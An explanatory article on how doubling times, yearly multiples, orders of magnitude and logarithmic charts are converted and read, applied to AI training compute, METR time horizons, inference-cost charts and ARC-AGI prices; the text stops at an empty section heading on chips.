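# How doubling times, annualized rates and logarithmic charts shape views of AI progress

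## What do the usual ways of stating growth mean, and how do they convert?

Many of the quantities that researchers use to track artificial intelligence (AI) grow several-fold each year, including the computing power used to train a model, the length of the tasks models can complete, and the revenue of the companies that sell access to them. Any single figure is out of date within months, so researchers, companies and journalists usually report growth instead, in one of several forms. A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and a yearly multiple is how many times larger it becomes in twelve months. Orders of magnitude (OOMs) count factors of ten. An annualized rate restates a month's or a quarter's figure as if it had lasted a year. A chart with a logarithmic axis shows steady growth as a straight line.

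These ways of stating growth convert into one another with a line or two of arithmetic, except for annualized rates, which need separate treatment. But each suits a different question, and readers often mistake a figure that suits one question for the answer to another.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in equal periods, so its doubling time stays fixed. In everyday speech, people mistakenly use the word to mean "fast". CEBM's *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer by statisticians and doctors at Oxford, illustrates the difference with the United Kingdom's first wave of Covid-19. The country had 11 confirmed cases on February 23, 2020, and added fewer than ten a day for several days. By March 23 it had 12,647. A single doubling time of about 2.8 days fits the whole month fairly well, even though the growth looks like a slow start followed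 by an explosion. The daily additions grew because the same factor applied to a larger number of cases.

The explainer adds that no real quantity grows this way forever. An epidemic, for example, slows as it runs out of people to infect. A doubling time therefore describes growth during the period the data cover, and using it to predict later growth assumes that the rate will hold.

### The conversions

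Write T for the doubling time in months and m for the yearly multiple. A year contains 12/T doublings, and each doubling multiplies the quantity by two, so:

m = 2^(12/T), and in the other direction T = 12 × log 2 ÷ log m

If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a multiple of m = 2^(12/T) in a year. The percentage growth over the year is (m − 1) × 100, and the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year is log₁₀ m, or about 3.6 ÷ T. A doubling time of seven months gives 12/7, or 1.71, doublings a year and a yearly multiple of 2^1.71, or 3.3x. When the doubling time is in days, 365 replaces 12, so a doubling every 131 days gives 2.79 doublings a year and a yearly multiple of 6.9x.

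| Doubling time | Yearly multiple | Growth over a year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2x | 100% | 0.30 |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 150% | 0.40 |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 230% | 0.52 |
| 6 months | 4x | 300% | 0.60 |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 400% | 0.70 |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9x | 590% | 0.84 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 900% | 1.00 |

The percentage column is the easiest to misread. A quantity that becomes five times as large has grown by 400%, not 500%. Converting percentages to doubling times can also cause errors. Investors divide 70 by the percentage growth rate, so money growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. Carnegie Mellon's *Stocks, Flows, and All That* (2020), lecture notes for a statistics course, derives the exact formula and shows that this shortcut works only when the growth rate is small. It fails at the rates common in AI. At 400% a year, it gives a doubling time of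 about two months, but the true figure is 5.2 months.

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, gives one trend in three of these units. Epoch is a nonprofit institute that keeps databases on AI models, chips and data centers. The dashboard reports that training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, has grown 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. It also gives this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 OOMs a year. The figures depend on which models count as frontier. Epoch puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000x, or four OOMs, which would take a little under six years at 0.7 OOMs a year, consistent with the period covered.

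Some published pairs agree less closely, and the formula is a quick way to check them. An earlier page, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), described the cost of training the largest models as "doubling every eight months" and, just below, as growing 2.4x a year. Growing 2.4x a year means doubling every 9.5 months, while doubling every eight months means growing 2.8x a year. After five years, costs would be about 80 times higher at the slower rate and 180 times higher at the faster one.

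A claim that growth is "20% faster" is unclear unless the writer names the quantity that changed by 20%. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, is best known for measuring the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of test tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and it described progress as 20% more rapid. The doubling time did fall by about 20%, but the number of doublings in a year rose by 26%, and the yearly multiple rose by about 50%, from 4.6x to 6.9x.

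### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 0 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 9,000 to 10,000. A logarithmic axis uses equal distances for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000.

An invented quantity starts at 100, triples every year for three years and then doubles every year for two. Its values are 100, 300, 900, 2,700, 5,400 and 10,800. On a linear chart, the first three points are near the bottom, and the last year's rise takes up half the height. The curve gets steeper every year because the quantity adds 200, then 600, 1,800, 2,700 and 5,400, so its shape would not lead a casual reader to suspect that growth had slowed from tripling to doubling.

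On a logarithmic chart the first four points form a straight line, because each year's tripling is a step of the same height. After the third year the line rises less steeply, because a doubling is a smaller step than a tripling, so the slowdown is easy to see. But the height of a step no longer shows how much was added. The step from 100 to 300 is taller than the step from 5,400 to 10,800, although the later one added 27 times as much.

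Some measures of AI progress grow by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant multiple. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and on Epoch AI's dashboard the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Growth like this plots as a straight line on a linear axis, so it has no fixed doubling time and the formulas above do not apply.

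### Level, rate and change of rate

The invented series contains three things that headlines tend to mix up. The level is how much of something there is at a given moment. The rate is how quickly the level is changing, either as an amount (5,400 a year) or as a proportion (2x a year). The change of rate is whether the rate is rising or falling. The Carnegie Mellon notes suggest using units to tell them apart. Wealth is a level, in dollars, and income is a rate, in dollars per year. A proportional growth rate has no dollars in its units, only "per year".

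A level can keep rising while its growth rate falls. In *Growth rates versus levels*, a primer from the Dallas Fed, one of the regional US central banks, employment in Texas rises from 13.1 million at the end of 2021 to 13.7 million and then 14.0 million over the next two years, while its annual growth falls from 6.1% to 4.4% to 2.6%. The same tables show that one place can add more jobs than another but grow more slowly. In 2023 the United States added about 3 million jobs and Texas 360,000, yet Texas grew faster, at 2.6% against 2.0%.

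AI computing power is a more extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If quarterly sales at the start of 2023 are set to 100, they reach 600 after a year of sixfold growth, then 1,500 and 3,750 after the next two years of 2.5x growth. The growth rate fell by more than half, but sales rose by 900 and then 2,250 in the slower years, compared with 500 in the fast one. A writer could fairly call this a sharp slowdown or a record expansion. Quarterly sales are also themselves a rate, at which new chips are added to the stock in use, so "AI compute is growing 2.5x a year" could refer to either sales or the stock, which can grow at different speeds.

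Researchers can also know a rate much better than a level. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They are more confident in that rate than in any one model's horizon, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all models together. If every estimate is twice what it should be, the line on a logarithmic chart is higher but has the same slope.

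### Matching the figure to the question

The doubling time is the most convenient figure for estimating when a quantity will cross a threshold. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends counting the doublings still to go, because each one takes the same time. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and treat a month of work as 167 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon would therefore require about a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, which would take 46 months at seven months per doubling or 28 months at 131 days. The same method shows how much an error in the measured horizon would change the date. If the true horizon were ten times shorter than the measured one, the seven-month trend would reach one month 3.3 doublings later, a delay of nearly two years.

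OOMs are most useful when several causes multiply together, because their logarithms add. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 and estimated that faster chips contributed 1.41x a year, larger numbers of chips 1.69x and longer training runs 1.53x. Adding the percentages (41, 69 and 53) wrongly suggests growth of 163%, or 2.6x. In OOMs the three are 0.15, 0.23 and 0.18, which sum to 0.56, or 3.6x. A statement such as "the number of chips accounts for 40% of the growth" also relies on OOMs, since 0.23 is about 40% of 0.56. Epoch's direct estimate of the whole trend was somewhat higher, at 4.2x, because its records for many models lack one or more of the three components.

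| What the reader wants to know | Convention that fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will it cross a threshold? | Doubling time | An eightfold rise is three doublings: 21 months at seven months each |
| How much larger will it be next year, if growth holds? | Yearly multiple | At 5x a year, 100 becomes 500 |
| How do several causes of growth add up? | OOMs | 0.15 + 0.23 + 0.18 = 0.56 OOMs a year |
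| Is the growth rate changing? | Logarithmic chart | The invented series bends after year three |
| How much did it add? | Linear chart | The invented series adds 5,400 in its last year |

### Confidence intervals

Every growth rate discussed here is estimated from limited data, and careful publishers give a range with it. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if repeated many times with fresh data. Kwa and colleagues built theirs by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random resamples of their own tasks and test runs, estimated the trend again for each, and measured how much the estimates varied. Their central estimate was a doubling every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. This kind of interval shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of similar tasks. It doesn't account for the possibility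 that the tasks are the wrong kind or that the trend is not exponential.

Uncertainty intervals for levels can be far wider than those for growth rates. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper bound is about eleven times the lower.

A symmetric interval around a doubling time becomes asymmetric when converted to annual growth. Suppose a doubling time is four months, give or take one. Four months corresponds to 8x growth a year, five months to 5.3x and three months to 16x, so the converted range extends 2.7 below 8x and 8 above it. This happens because annual growth is 2^(12/T), where T is the doubling time in months. Shortening T from four months to three adds a whole doubling per year, while lengthening it to five removes only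 0.6 of one, and the exponent magnifies the difference.

Published estimates also have uneven ranges once converted to annual growth. The 207-day doubling time, which the paper gives as "roughly ±19%", becomes 3.4x a year with a range of 2.9x to 4.6x. Attaching ±19% to the 3.4x would wrongly give 2.8x to 4.0x. METR's later estimate of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, becomes 6.9x a year with a range of 4.8x to 10.6x. The safe method is to convert each end of the range separately rather than reuse the plus-or-minus percentage.

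An interval that looks even as an annual growth rate can also become lopsided as a doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, which converts to a doubling time of 5.2 months with a range of 4.6 to 6.0. The effect is much larger when the data are thin. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, or a doubling time of 5.6 months with a range of 3.4 to 20.5. Epoch AI's ranges are not directly comparable with METR's, because Epoch AI generally uses 90% intervals and METR uses 95% intervals, which are wider on the same data.

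## How do people read doubling times, yearly multiples and logarithmic charts?

People usually guess far too low when they estimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, because they tend to add a similar amount for each period instead of multiplying by the same factor. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth for biologists, illustrates it with an empty Olympic swimming pool. One drop of water falls in, and the number of drops then doubles every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but at five minutes, after 30 of the 36 doublings, it is only about 1.5% full.

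In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria described people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In their experiments, people with more background in mathematics or more experience of growth processes did no better than others, and seeing the numbers in tables did not help. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) reviews later work. Attempts to teach people out of the bias have worked in some studies and failed in others.

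### Growth rates and doubling times

The size of the error depends on how the growth is stated. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested this on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, during the first Covid-19 lockdown. The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some were told that cases were growing by 26% a day and others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate apart from rounding. Everyone answered by intuition, without a calculator. The correct number of cases after 30 days was about 1 million.

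Among students who saw the growth rate, the median answer was 15,000 and 90% guessed too low. Among those who saw the doubling time, the median was 256,000 and 67% guessed too low. Starting from 974, it takes about four doublings to reach 15,000, about eight to reach 256,000 and ten to reach the correct answer. Adding the first day's increase 30 times would give about 8,600, so the median answer in the growth-rate group was much closer to straight-line growth than to the correct answer. The doubling-time group probably did better because its version takes ten easy steps and the growth-rate version takes thirty awkward ones, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

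Two other groups estimated how long the country would take to reach 1 million cases. The median answer was correct, at 30 days, both for students who saw a growth rate and for those who saw a doubling time. But only 21% of the students who saw doubling times overestimated the time, compared with 42% of those who saw growth rates.

The same pattern appeared when Schonger and Sele asked about the benefit of slowing the disease's growth to 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. The slowdown would prevent about 985,000 cases in the first month, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among students given doubling times. Other students estimated how much time the slowdown would gain. Their median answer was 60 days with growth rates and 50 days with doubling times, and the correct answer was about 50 days.

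Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Most of the students who had to predict case numbers guessed too low. Yet when Schonger and Sele later showed them the question again and asked how other participants had answered, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times said the others had guessed too low.

AI trends are often given as yearly multiples, which the experiment did not include. Projecting a yearly multiple takes fewer multiplications than projecting a daily percentage, but a reader can make the same mistake with it. A quantity that grows 4x a year gains three times its starting size in the first year. Someone who adds that same amount every year expects the quantity to reach 16 times its starting size after five years, but it will reach 1,024 times. "Doubling every six months" describes the same growth as ten doublings over five years, which many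 people remember as roughly a thousandfold increase.

### Why equal cuts in a doubling time are unequal

Changes in doubling times can also mislead readers. A drop from seven months to six looks as large as a drop from four to three, but the first raises the yearly multiple from 3.3x to 4x and the second raises it from 8x to 16x.

With a doubling time of T months, a year contains 12/T doublings. Cutting T by one month adds 12/(T−1) − 12/T = 12/(T(T−1)) doublings a year. That is 0.29 doublings when T is seven and one doubling when T is four. The difference between these two cases is even larger in yearly multiples.

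| Change in doubling time | Doublings a year | Yearly multiple | Time to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 11 months | 1.00 to 1.09 | 2x to 2.1x | 120 to 110 months |
| 7 to 6 months | 1.71 to 2.00 | 3.3x to 4x | 70 to 60 months |
| 4 to 3 months | 3 to 4 | 8x to 16x | 40 to 30 months |
| 3 to 2 months | 4 to 6 | 16x to 64x | 30 to 20 months |

Drivers face the same problem with fuel economy. Over 100 miles, a car that improves from 10 to 15 miles per gallon saves 3.3 gallons, while one that improves from 30 to 35 saves only half a gallon. The decision researchers Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people treat equal gains in miles per gallon as equal savings in fuel, an error they named the MPG illusion. Readers may make the same mistake with doubling times, but this is an inference from the similar arithmetic, since Larrick and Soll studied cars. Doubling times also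 add a step, because fuel use depends on the reciprocal of miles per gallon, while annual growth depends on 2 raised to the reciprocal of the doubling time in years.

The last column of the table shows when the mistake is harmless. Each month cut from the doubling time brings forward the date of reaching a given threshold by the same amount, because the number of doublings still needed does not change.

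Averaging doubling times causes a related error. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months for one year and every twelve months for the next. The simple average is eight months, which implies three doublings in two years, or 8x growth. The quantity actually doubles three times in the first year and once in the second, for 16x growth, so its doubling time over the two years is six months. Averaging the doublings per year and converting back gives the correct figure.

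Rounding to the nearest month also matters more as doubling times shorten. "About twelve months" could mean 11.5 to 12.5 months, which gives a yearly multiple between 1.9x and 2.1x. "About four months" could mean 3.5 to 4.5 months, which gives a yearly multiple between 6.3x and 10.8x.

### What readers get wrong on logarithmic charts

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many newspapers plotted cases and deaths on logarithmic axes, and several research teams tested whether readers understood them. In the largest experiment described here, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020, *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of total US Covid-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020, half with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one.

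One question was whether deaths had risen more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. On the linear chart 84% answered correctly, and on the logarithmic chart 41%. More people died in the later period, but the proportional increase was smaller, so it was the smaller step on the logarithmic chart, and a reader who judged by height would choose the wrong period. The gap was wider on a similar question about an invented disease, which nobody could answer from the news. The paper's regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered correctly.

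The participants also predicted total deaths one week later. The total was 39,014 on the day of the survey and rose 39% over the week, to 54,256. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Romano and colleagues give the average predictions as 63,429 for the linear group and 71,250 for the logarithmic group. Both averages were too high, the opposite of the error that exponential growth bias produces. Romano and colleagues suggest that the high number at the top of the logarithmic axis raised people's guesses. The regression results imply that 64% of the logarithmic group and 53% of the linear group gave predictions outside the 99% interval of a standard statistical forecast. The two groups were about equally confident.

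The paper's other main claim, that the choice of axis changes which policies people want, has weaker support. In a direct comparison, the two groups did not differ detectably in support for closing businesses, preferred reopening dates, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for them, and the difference in worry was only borderline. Clear differences appear only after the researchers control for other variables, including how each person answered the comprehension and prediction questions. The axis had changed those answers, and controlling for something the treatment changed can distort the comparison. Romano and colleagues also cite a Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues in which the axis made no difference to respondents.

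Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also found worse predictions with logarithmic axes, but their evidence is mixed. In one study, 266 online workers saw real case counts for four countries and predicted them up to ten days ahead. In another, 403 workers did the same for an invented outbreak that grew by a known formula. The logarithmic axis increased the average error in both studies, according to an analysis the researchers chose after seeing the data. The tests they had committed to in advance found no significant effect in either study. They argue that their original plan was poor because its rule for outliers left in answers that were clearly wrong.

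Other results in the same studies are firmer. Most predictions were too low whichever axis people saw, 77% in the first study and 72% in the second. In the second study, one extra correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with a larger gain in accuracy than switching from a logarithmic to a linear axis. The abstract of an earlier version, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that people who saw logarithmic charts considered Covid-19 less dangerous, and that teaching reduced the effects but did not remove them.

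Experts also have trouble with logarithmic charts. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Menge and colleagues in which professional ecologists interpreted charts more accurately when the axes were linear than when they were logarithmic.

### Description and prediction

Other experiments found that logarithmic charts help. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that people with logarithmic charts gave more accurate forecasts, and that changing the range of the vertical axis shifted answers only for people with linear charts. Ciccione and colleagues (2022), covered in the same review, also found that a logarithmic scale can reduce the underestimation of exponential growth, but that people overestimate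 on logarithmic charts when the data points lie exactly on the curve.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they had set different tasks, so they gave the same people both kinds. They showed 95 students in Vilnius a chart of invented daily Covid-19 cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The Czech outbreak followed the same course as the Spanish one but started later. The students answered three questions that required them to describe the data and two that required them to make predictions.

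| Question | Correct on linear chart | Correct on logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| When did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

In the last question, students had to give the number of Czech cases on day 10, which was 640. They guessed too low on the linear chart and too high on the logarithmic one.

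The mistake on the first question is common. The point for Spain was halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000, and many students chose 500, as they would on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the halfway value is the same multiple from each end, about 316, so the right choice was 300. Computer science students made this mistake more often than language students (62% against 31%), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

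The researchers then showed each student two slides explaining the chart they had seen, and asked the same questions again. Correct answers to the first question on the logarithmic chart rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. On the linear chart, correct answers to the Spain-or-Finland question rose from 61% to 93% across both groups. The students probably learned less from the slides than these gains suggest, because they were answering repeated questions about data they had already seen, and no comparison group repeated the test without the slides. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note that the slides may simply have prompted people to look more carefully.

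Studies consistently find that people read amounts and increases much better on linear charts than on logarithmic ones. The evidence on prediction is divided, probably in part because the studies differ in how long and how fast the growth was. Romano and colleagues asked about one week, in which deaths rose by 39%. A curve is nearly straight over so short a span, so extending it by eye on a linear chart works well. Hutzler and colleagues asked participants to predict ten days in which cases grew at least sevenfold, and extending a linear chart by eye over that period leads to a large underestimate. A commenter on the blog post by Romano and colleagues similarly suggested that a forecast four weeks ahead might have favored the logarithmic chart, and Romano and colleagues replied that they could not rule this out. The invented outbreak of Ryan and Evers fits this explanation less well, since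 it grew exponentially and the logarithmic axis still made predictions slightly worse, though that result depended on the later analysis.

### Logarithmic vertical axes on AI charts

These chart experiments used data on epidemics and ecology, so applying their results to AI charts is an inference. AI charts usually cover years of several-fold annual growth, which is closer to the conditions in which logarithmic charts helped people make predictions. But readers may also use these charts to judge how large the latest gain was, and people did badly at that task with logarithmic axes.

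The halfway mistake from Vilnius would be worse on many AI charts, because their gridlines are often further apart in value. On a chart of training compute with gridlines at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, a point halfway between them stands for 10^25. A reader who treats the axis as linear would put it at about 5 × 10^25, about five times the correct value.

Uncertainty also looks smaller on a logarithmic chart. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over twenty. It covers more than three-quarters of a linear axis from zero to 24 hours, but about a fifth of a logarithmic axis from one second to 24 hours. The interval also looks more symmetric on the logarithmic axis, where the part above the estimate is about one and a half times as long as the part below it, compared with about five times on the linear axis. The logarithmic chart is a fair picture for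 a reader who thinks in multiples, since the true value could be about 2.7 times lower or 4.2 times higher than the estimate. But a reader who wants to know whether the model can handle a two-hour task or a twenty-hour one can easily miss that the interval includes both.

A linear chart instead obscures early progress, because the earliest models, with horizons of seconds or minutes, all sit on its bottom edge. Romano and colleagues recommended linear charts as the default for the general public, or linear and logarithmic charts together. Showing both suits AI trends better, because readers want to see the size of the latest gain as well as the trend.

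### Logarithmic cost axes

Some AI charts plot a test score on an ordinary vertical axis against computing power or cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that such charts led many people to overrate OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. These models perform better with more inference compute, the computing power used to answer each question.

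When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition against the computing power used. The points climbed in a fairly straight line, but each step to the right multiplied the computing power by the same factor. If ten times as much computing power adds ten percentage points, a model at 40% needs 10 times as much to reach 50%, 100 times to reach 60% and 1,000 times to reach 70%. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes this exponential growth in computing power look steady, so the result looks more impressive than it is, while a logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential progress look steady and so understates what the field has achieved.

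Ord compared o1 with a brute-force method, which runs a model hundreds or thousands of times on a problem and keeps the best answer. Its results also form a fairly straight line on a logarithmic cost axis as scores climb from about 20% to 80%, so a straight line cannot show that a model does anything cleverer than repeated attempts. Ord guessed that o1 did, but thought OpenAI's published data, including a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, gave little evidence either way.

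A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale for computing power means that each equal gain in score takes exponentially more computing power. This is less discouraging when computing power also grows exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for training grows 5x a year. If that growth continues, a score that rises ten points for each tenfold increase in computing power will rise about seven points a year.

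The argument about o3 concerned ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and were hard for earlier models. OpenAI's o1 models had scored up to 32%, and o3 reached 76% in a cheaper setting and 88% in an expensive one. The expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much computing power as the cheapest version of o1, and Ord put its cost at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Because OpenAI had not tested the two models at the same cost, the chart could not show how much better o3 was at a given price. OpenAI had also tuned o3, but not o1, for these puzzles.

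Ord then estimated how long it would take for o3's score to become affordable. Better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed by about 3x a year, and the price of computing power was falling by about 1.4x a year, so the total cost was falling by about 4x a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years. He concluded that o3 had shown what would be possible at normal cost around 2030, and that readers were mistaken to see its score as three months of progress.

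Many people replied that the price would soon come down, but at first it seemed to rise. In April 2025, Ord (2025) pointed out that the cost estimate for o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and he presumed that the expensive setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. A later DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, put the cost of the 88% score at roughly $4,500 per puzzle.

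The critics were right about the price. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives a Chinese model dated July 31, 2026 a score of 89% at $0.02 per puzzle. Even compared with the lowest estimate for o3, the price fell 150,000-fold in about 19 months. At Ord's rate of 4x a year, it would have fallen about 9-fold. The drop on these puzzles may exaggerate the general trend, since developers had a year and a half to train models on similar problems. On ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the test, the same model scored 61% at $0.04 per puzzle.

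The forecast was wrong because it applied an average rate of cost reduction to a result that was unusually expensive when it first appeared. Ord's reading of the chart still holds despite the later change in prices, because the chart did not compare the two models at equal cost. But the outcome does count against his view that making a system cheaper by a constant factor, which moves its whole curve to the left, is usually not great progress, and that a steeper curve or a higher ceiling would be better evidence. A constant factor of 150,000 takes a task from far more expensive than human labor to far cheaper.

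Another reply, the LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, accepts that steep costs probably limit everyday use. But it argues that the cost curve would matter much less if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, because one success might be worth the price. The post leaves open whether such spending thresholds exist.

Ord asked companies to test each model at several levels of spending, make the ranges overlap, and show results for brute force and for people on the same chart. ARC Prize has adopted part of this in its *Leaderboard*, which plots scores against cost per task and connects the points for one model at different levels of reasoning. Readers can compare two models at the same cost and see where extra spending stops helping.

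## What is being counted when AI computing power is said to grow five times a year?

Reports often say that AI computing power grows five times a year, but Epoch AI gives that figure only for the compute used to train the largest language models since 2020. "Compute growth" can also refer to the training compute of all notable models, the computing power of the chips that companies sell each quarter, or the computing power of every AI chip in existence. Epoch AI's growth rates for these quantities range from 2.3x to 5x a year. Over five years, the lowest rate gives 64-fold growth and the highest gives 3,125-fold growth.

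| What grows | Period | Yearly multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | Since 2010 | 4.4x | 5.6 months |
| Training compute of frontier models (ten largest at release) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| Training compute of the largest language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months |
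| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips in existence | During 2025 | 3x | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of Nvidia chips in existence | Since 2019 | 2.3x | 10 months |

### Training runs

Training compute is measured for each model, so its growth rate depends on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, was highly cited, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than a million dollars to develop. A frontier model ranked among the top ten in training compute when it was released. The 5x annual trend for language models is based on the top five.

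These choices matter most for language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017, when the Transformer design behind today's models appeared, and May 2024. Training compute for the ten largest language models grew only about 5x a year after mid-2020. Part of the 9.5x was a one-time catch-up, because early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

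The frontier figure also depends on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which were unusual in using most of their training compute to simulate games. Frontier compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018 if they are excluded, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x, but 3.3x a year if they are included, because they raise the starting point of the later trend. Over five years, 4.2x a year compounds to about 1,300-fold growth and 3.3x to about 390-fold.

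Individual estimates are rough because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI often estimates it from the chips, the training time or the size of the model, and labels its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Errors of that size matter little to a trend that covers a 10,000-fold rise, unless the recent estimates are all too high or all too low. Epoch AI also had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a trend "since 2020" is based mostly on earlier models.

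### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

The best-known estimate of compute growth is much higher than any rate in the table. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year, for a total rise of more than 300,000x. They calculated that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capacity about every two years, would have given only 7x. The first version of the post, whose figures are preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, which would have given 12x.

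Amodei and Hernandez wrote that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, might plausibly arrive soon. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher, thought this was the common reading, but argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. For example, if it took 300,000 times as much compute to get from the results of 2012 to those of 2018, further gains of that size would be extremely expensive, and budgets can't grow elevenfold a year for long.

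*AI and Compute*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every four years. At that rate, doubling compute every 3.4 months requires spending to grow almost tenfold a year. The paper finds that the cost would become unsustainable, measured against GDP, before the end of the decade. It reaches the same conclusion when it assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

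By then, growth had already fallen behind the trend. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added later large experiments to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. The contrast looked starker because OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the two outliers that Epoch AI later removed. Ending a trend line on an outlier like this makes growth look too fast before it and too slow after it.

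Growth then picked up again. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25. Starting from GPT-3, the different growth rates predict very different sizes for GPT-4:

| Growth rate | Predicted training compute for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 4x a year | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5x a year | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Doubling every 3.4 months (11.5x a year) | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

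OpenAI's rate gives a figure about 14 times too high. The first two rows are less impressive than they look because Epoch AI estimated those rates from data that included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have estimated growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The true value falls inside that range, but the top is about nine times the bottom.

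Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, gives a fairer test. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times GPT-3's compute after a little over five years, or 4.2x a year. Compute grew far more slowly than OpenAI's trend implied, but systems still advanced far beyond those of 2018, as readers of the trend had expected.

### Chips sold and chips in existence

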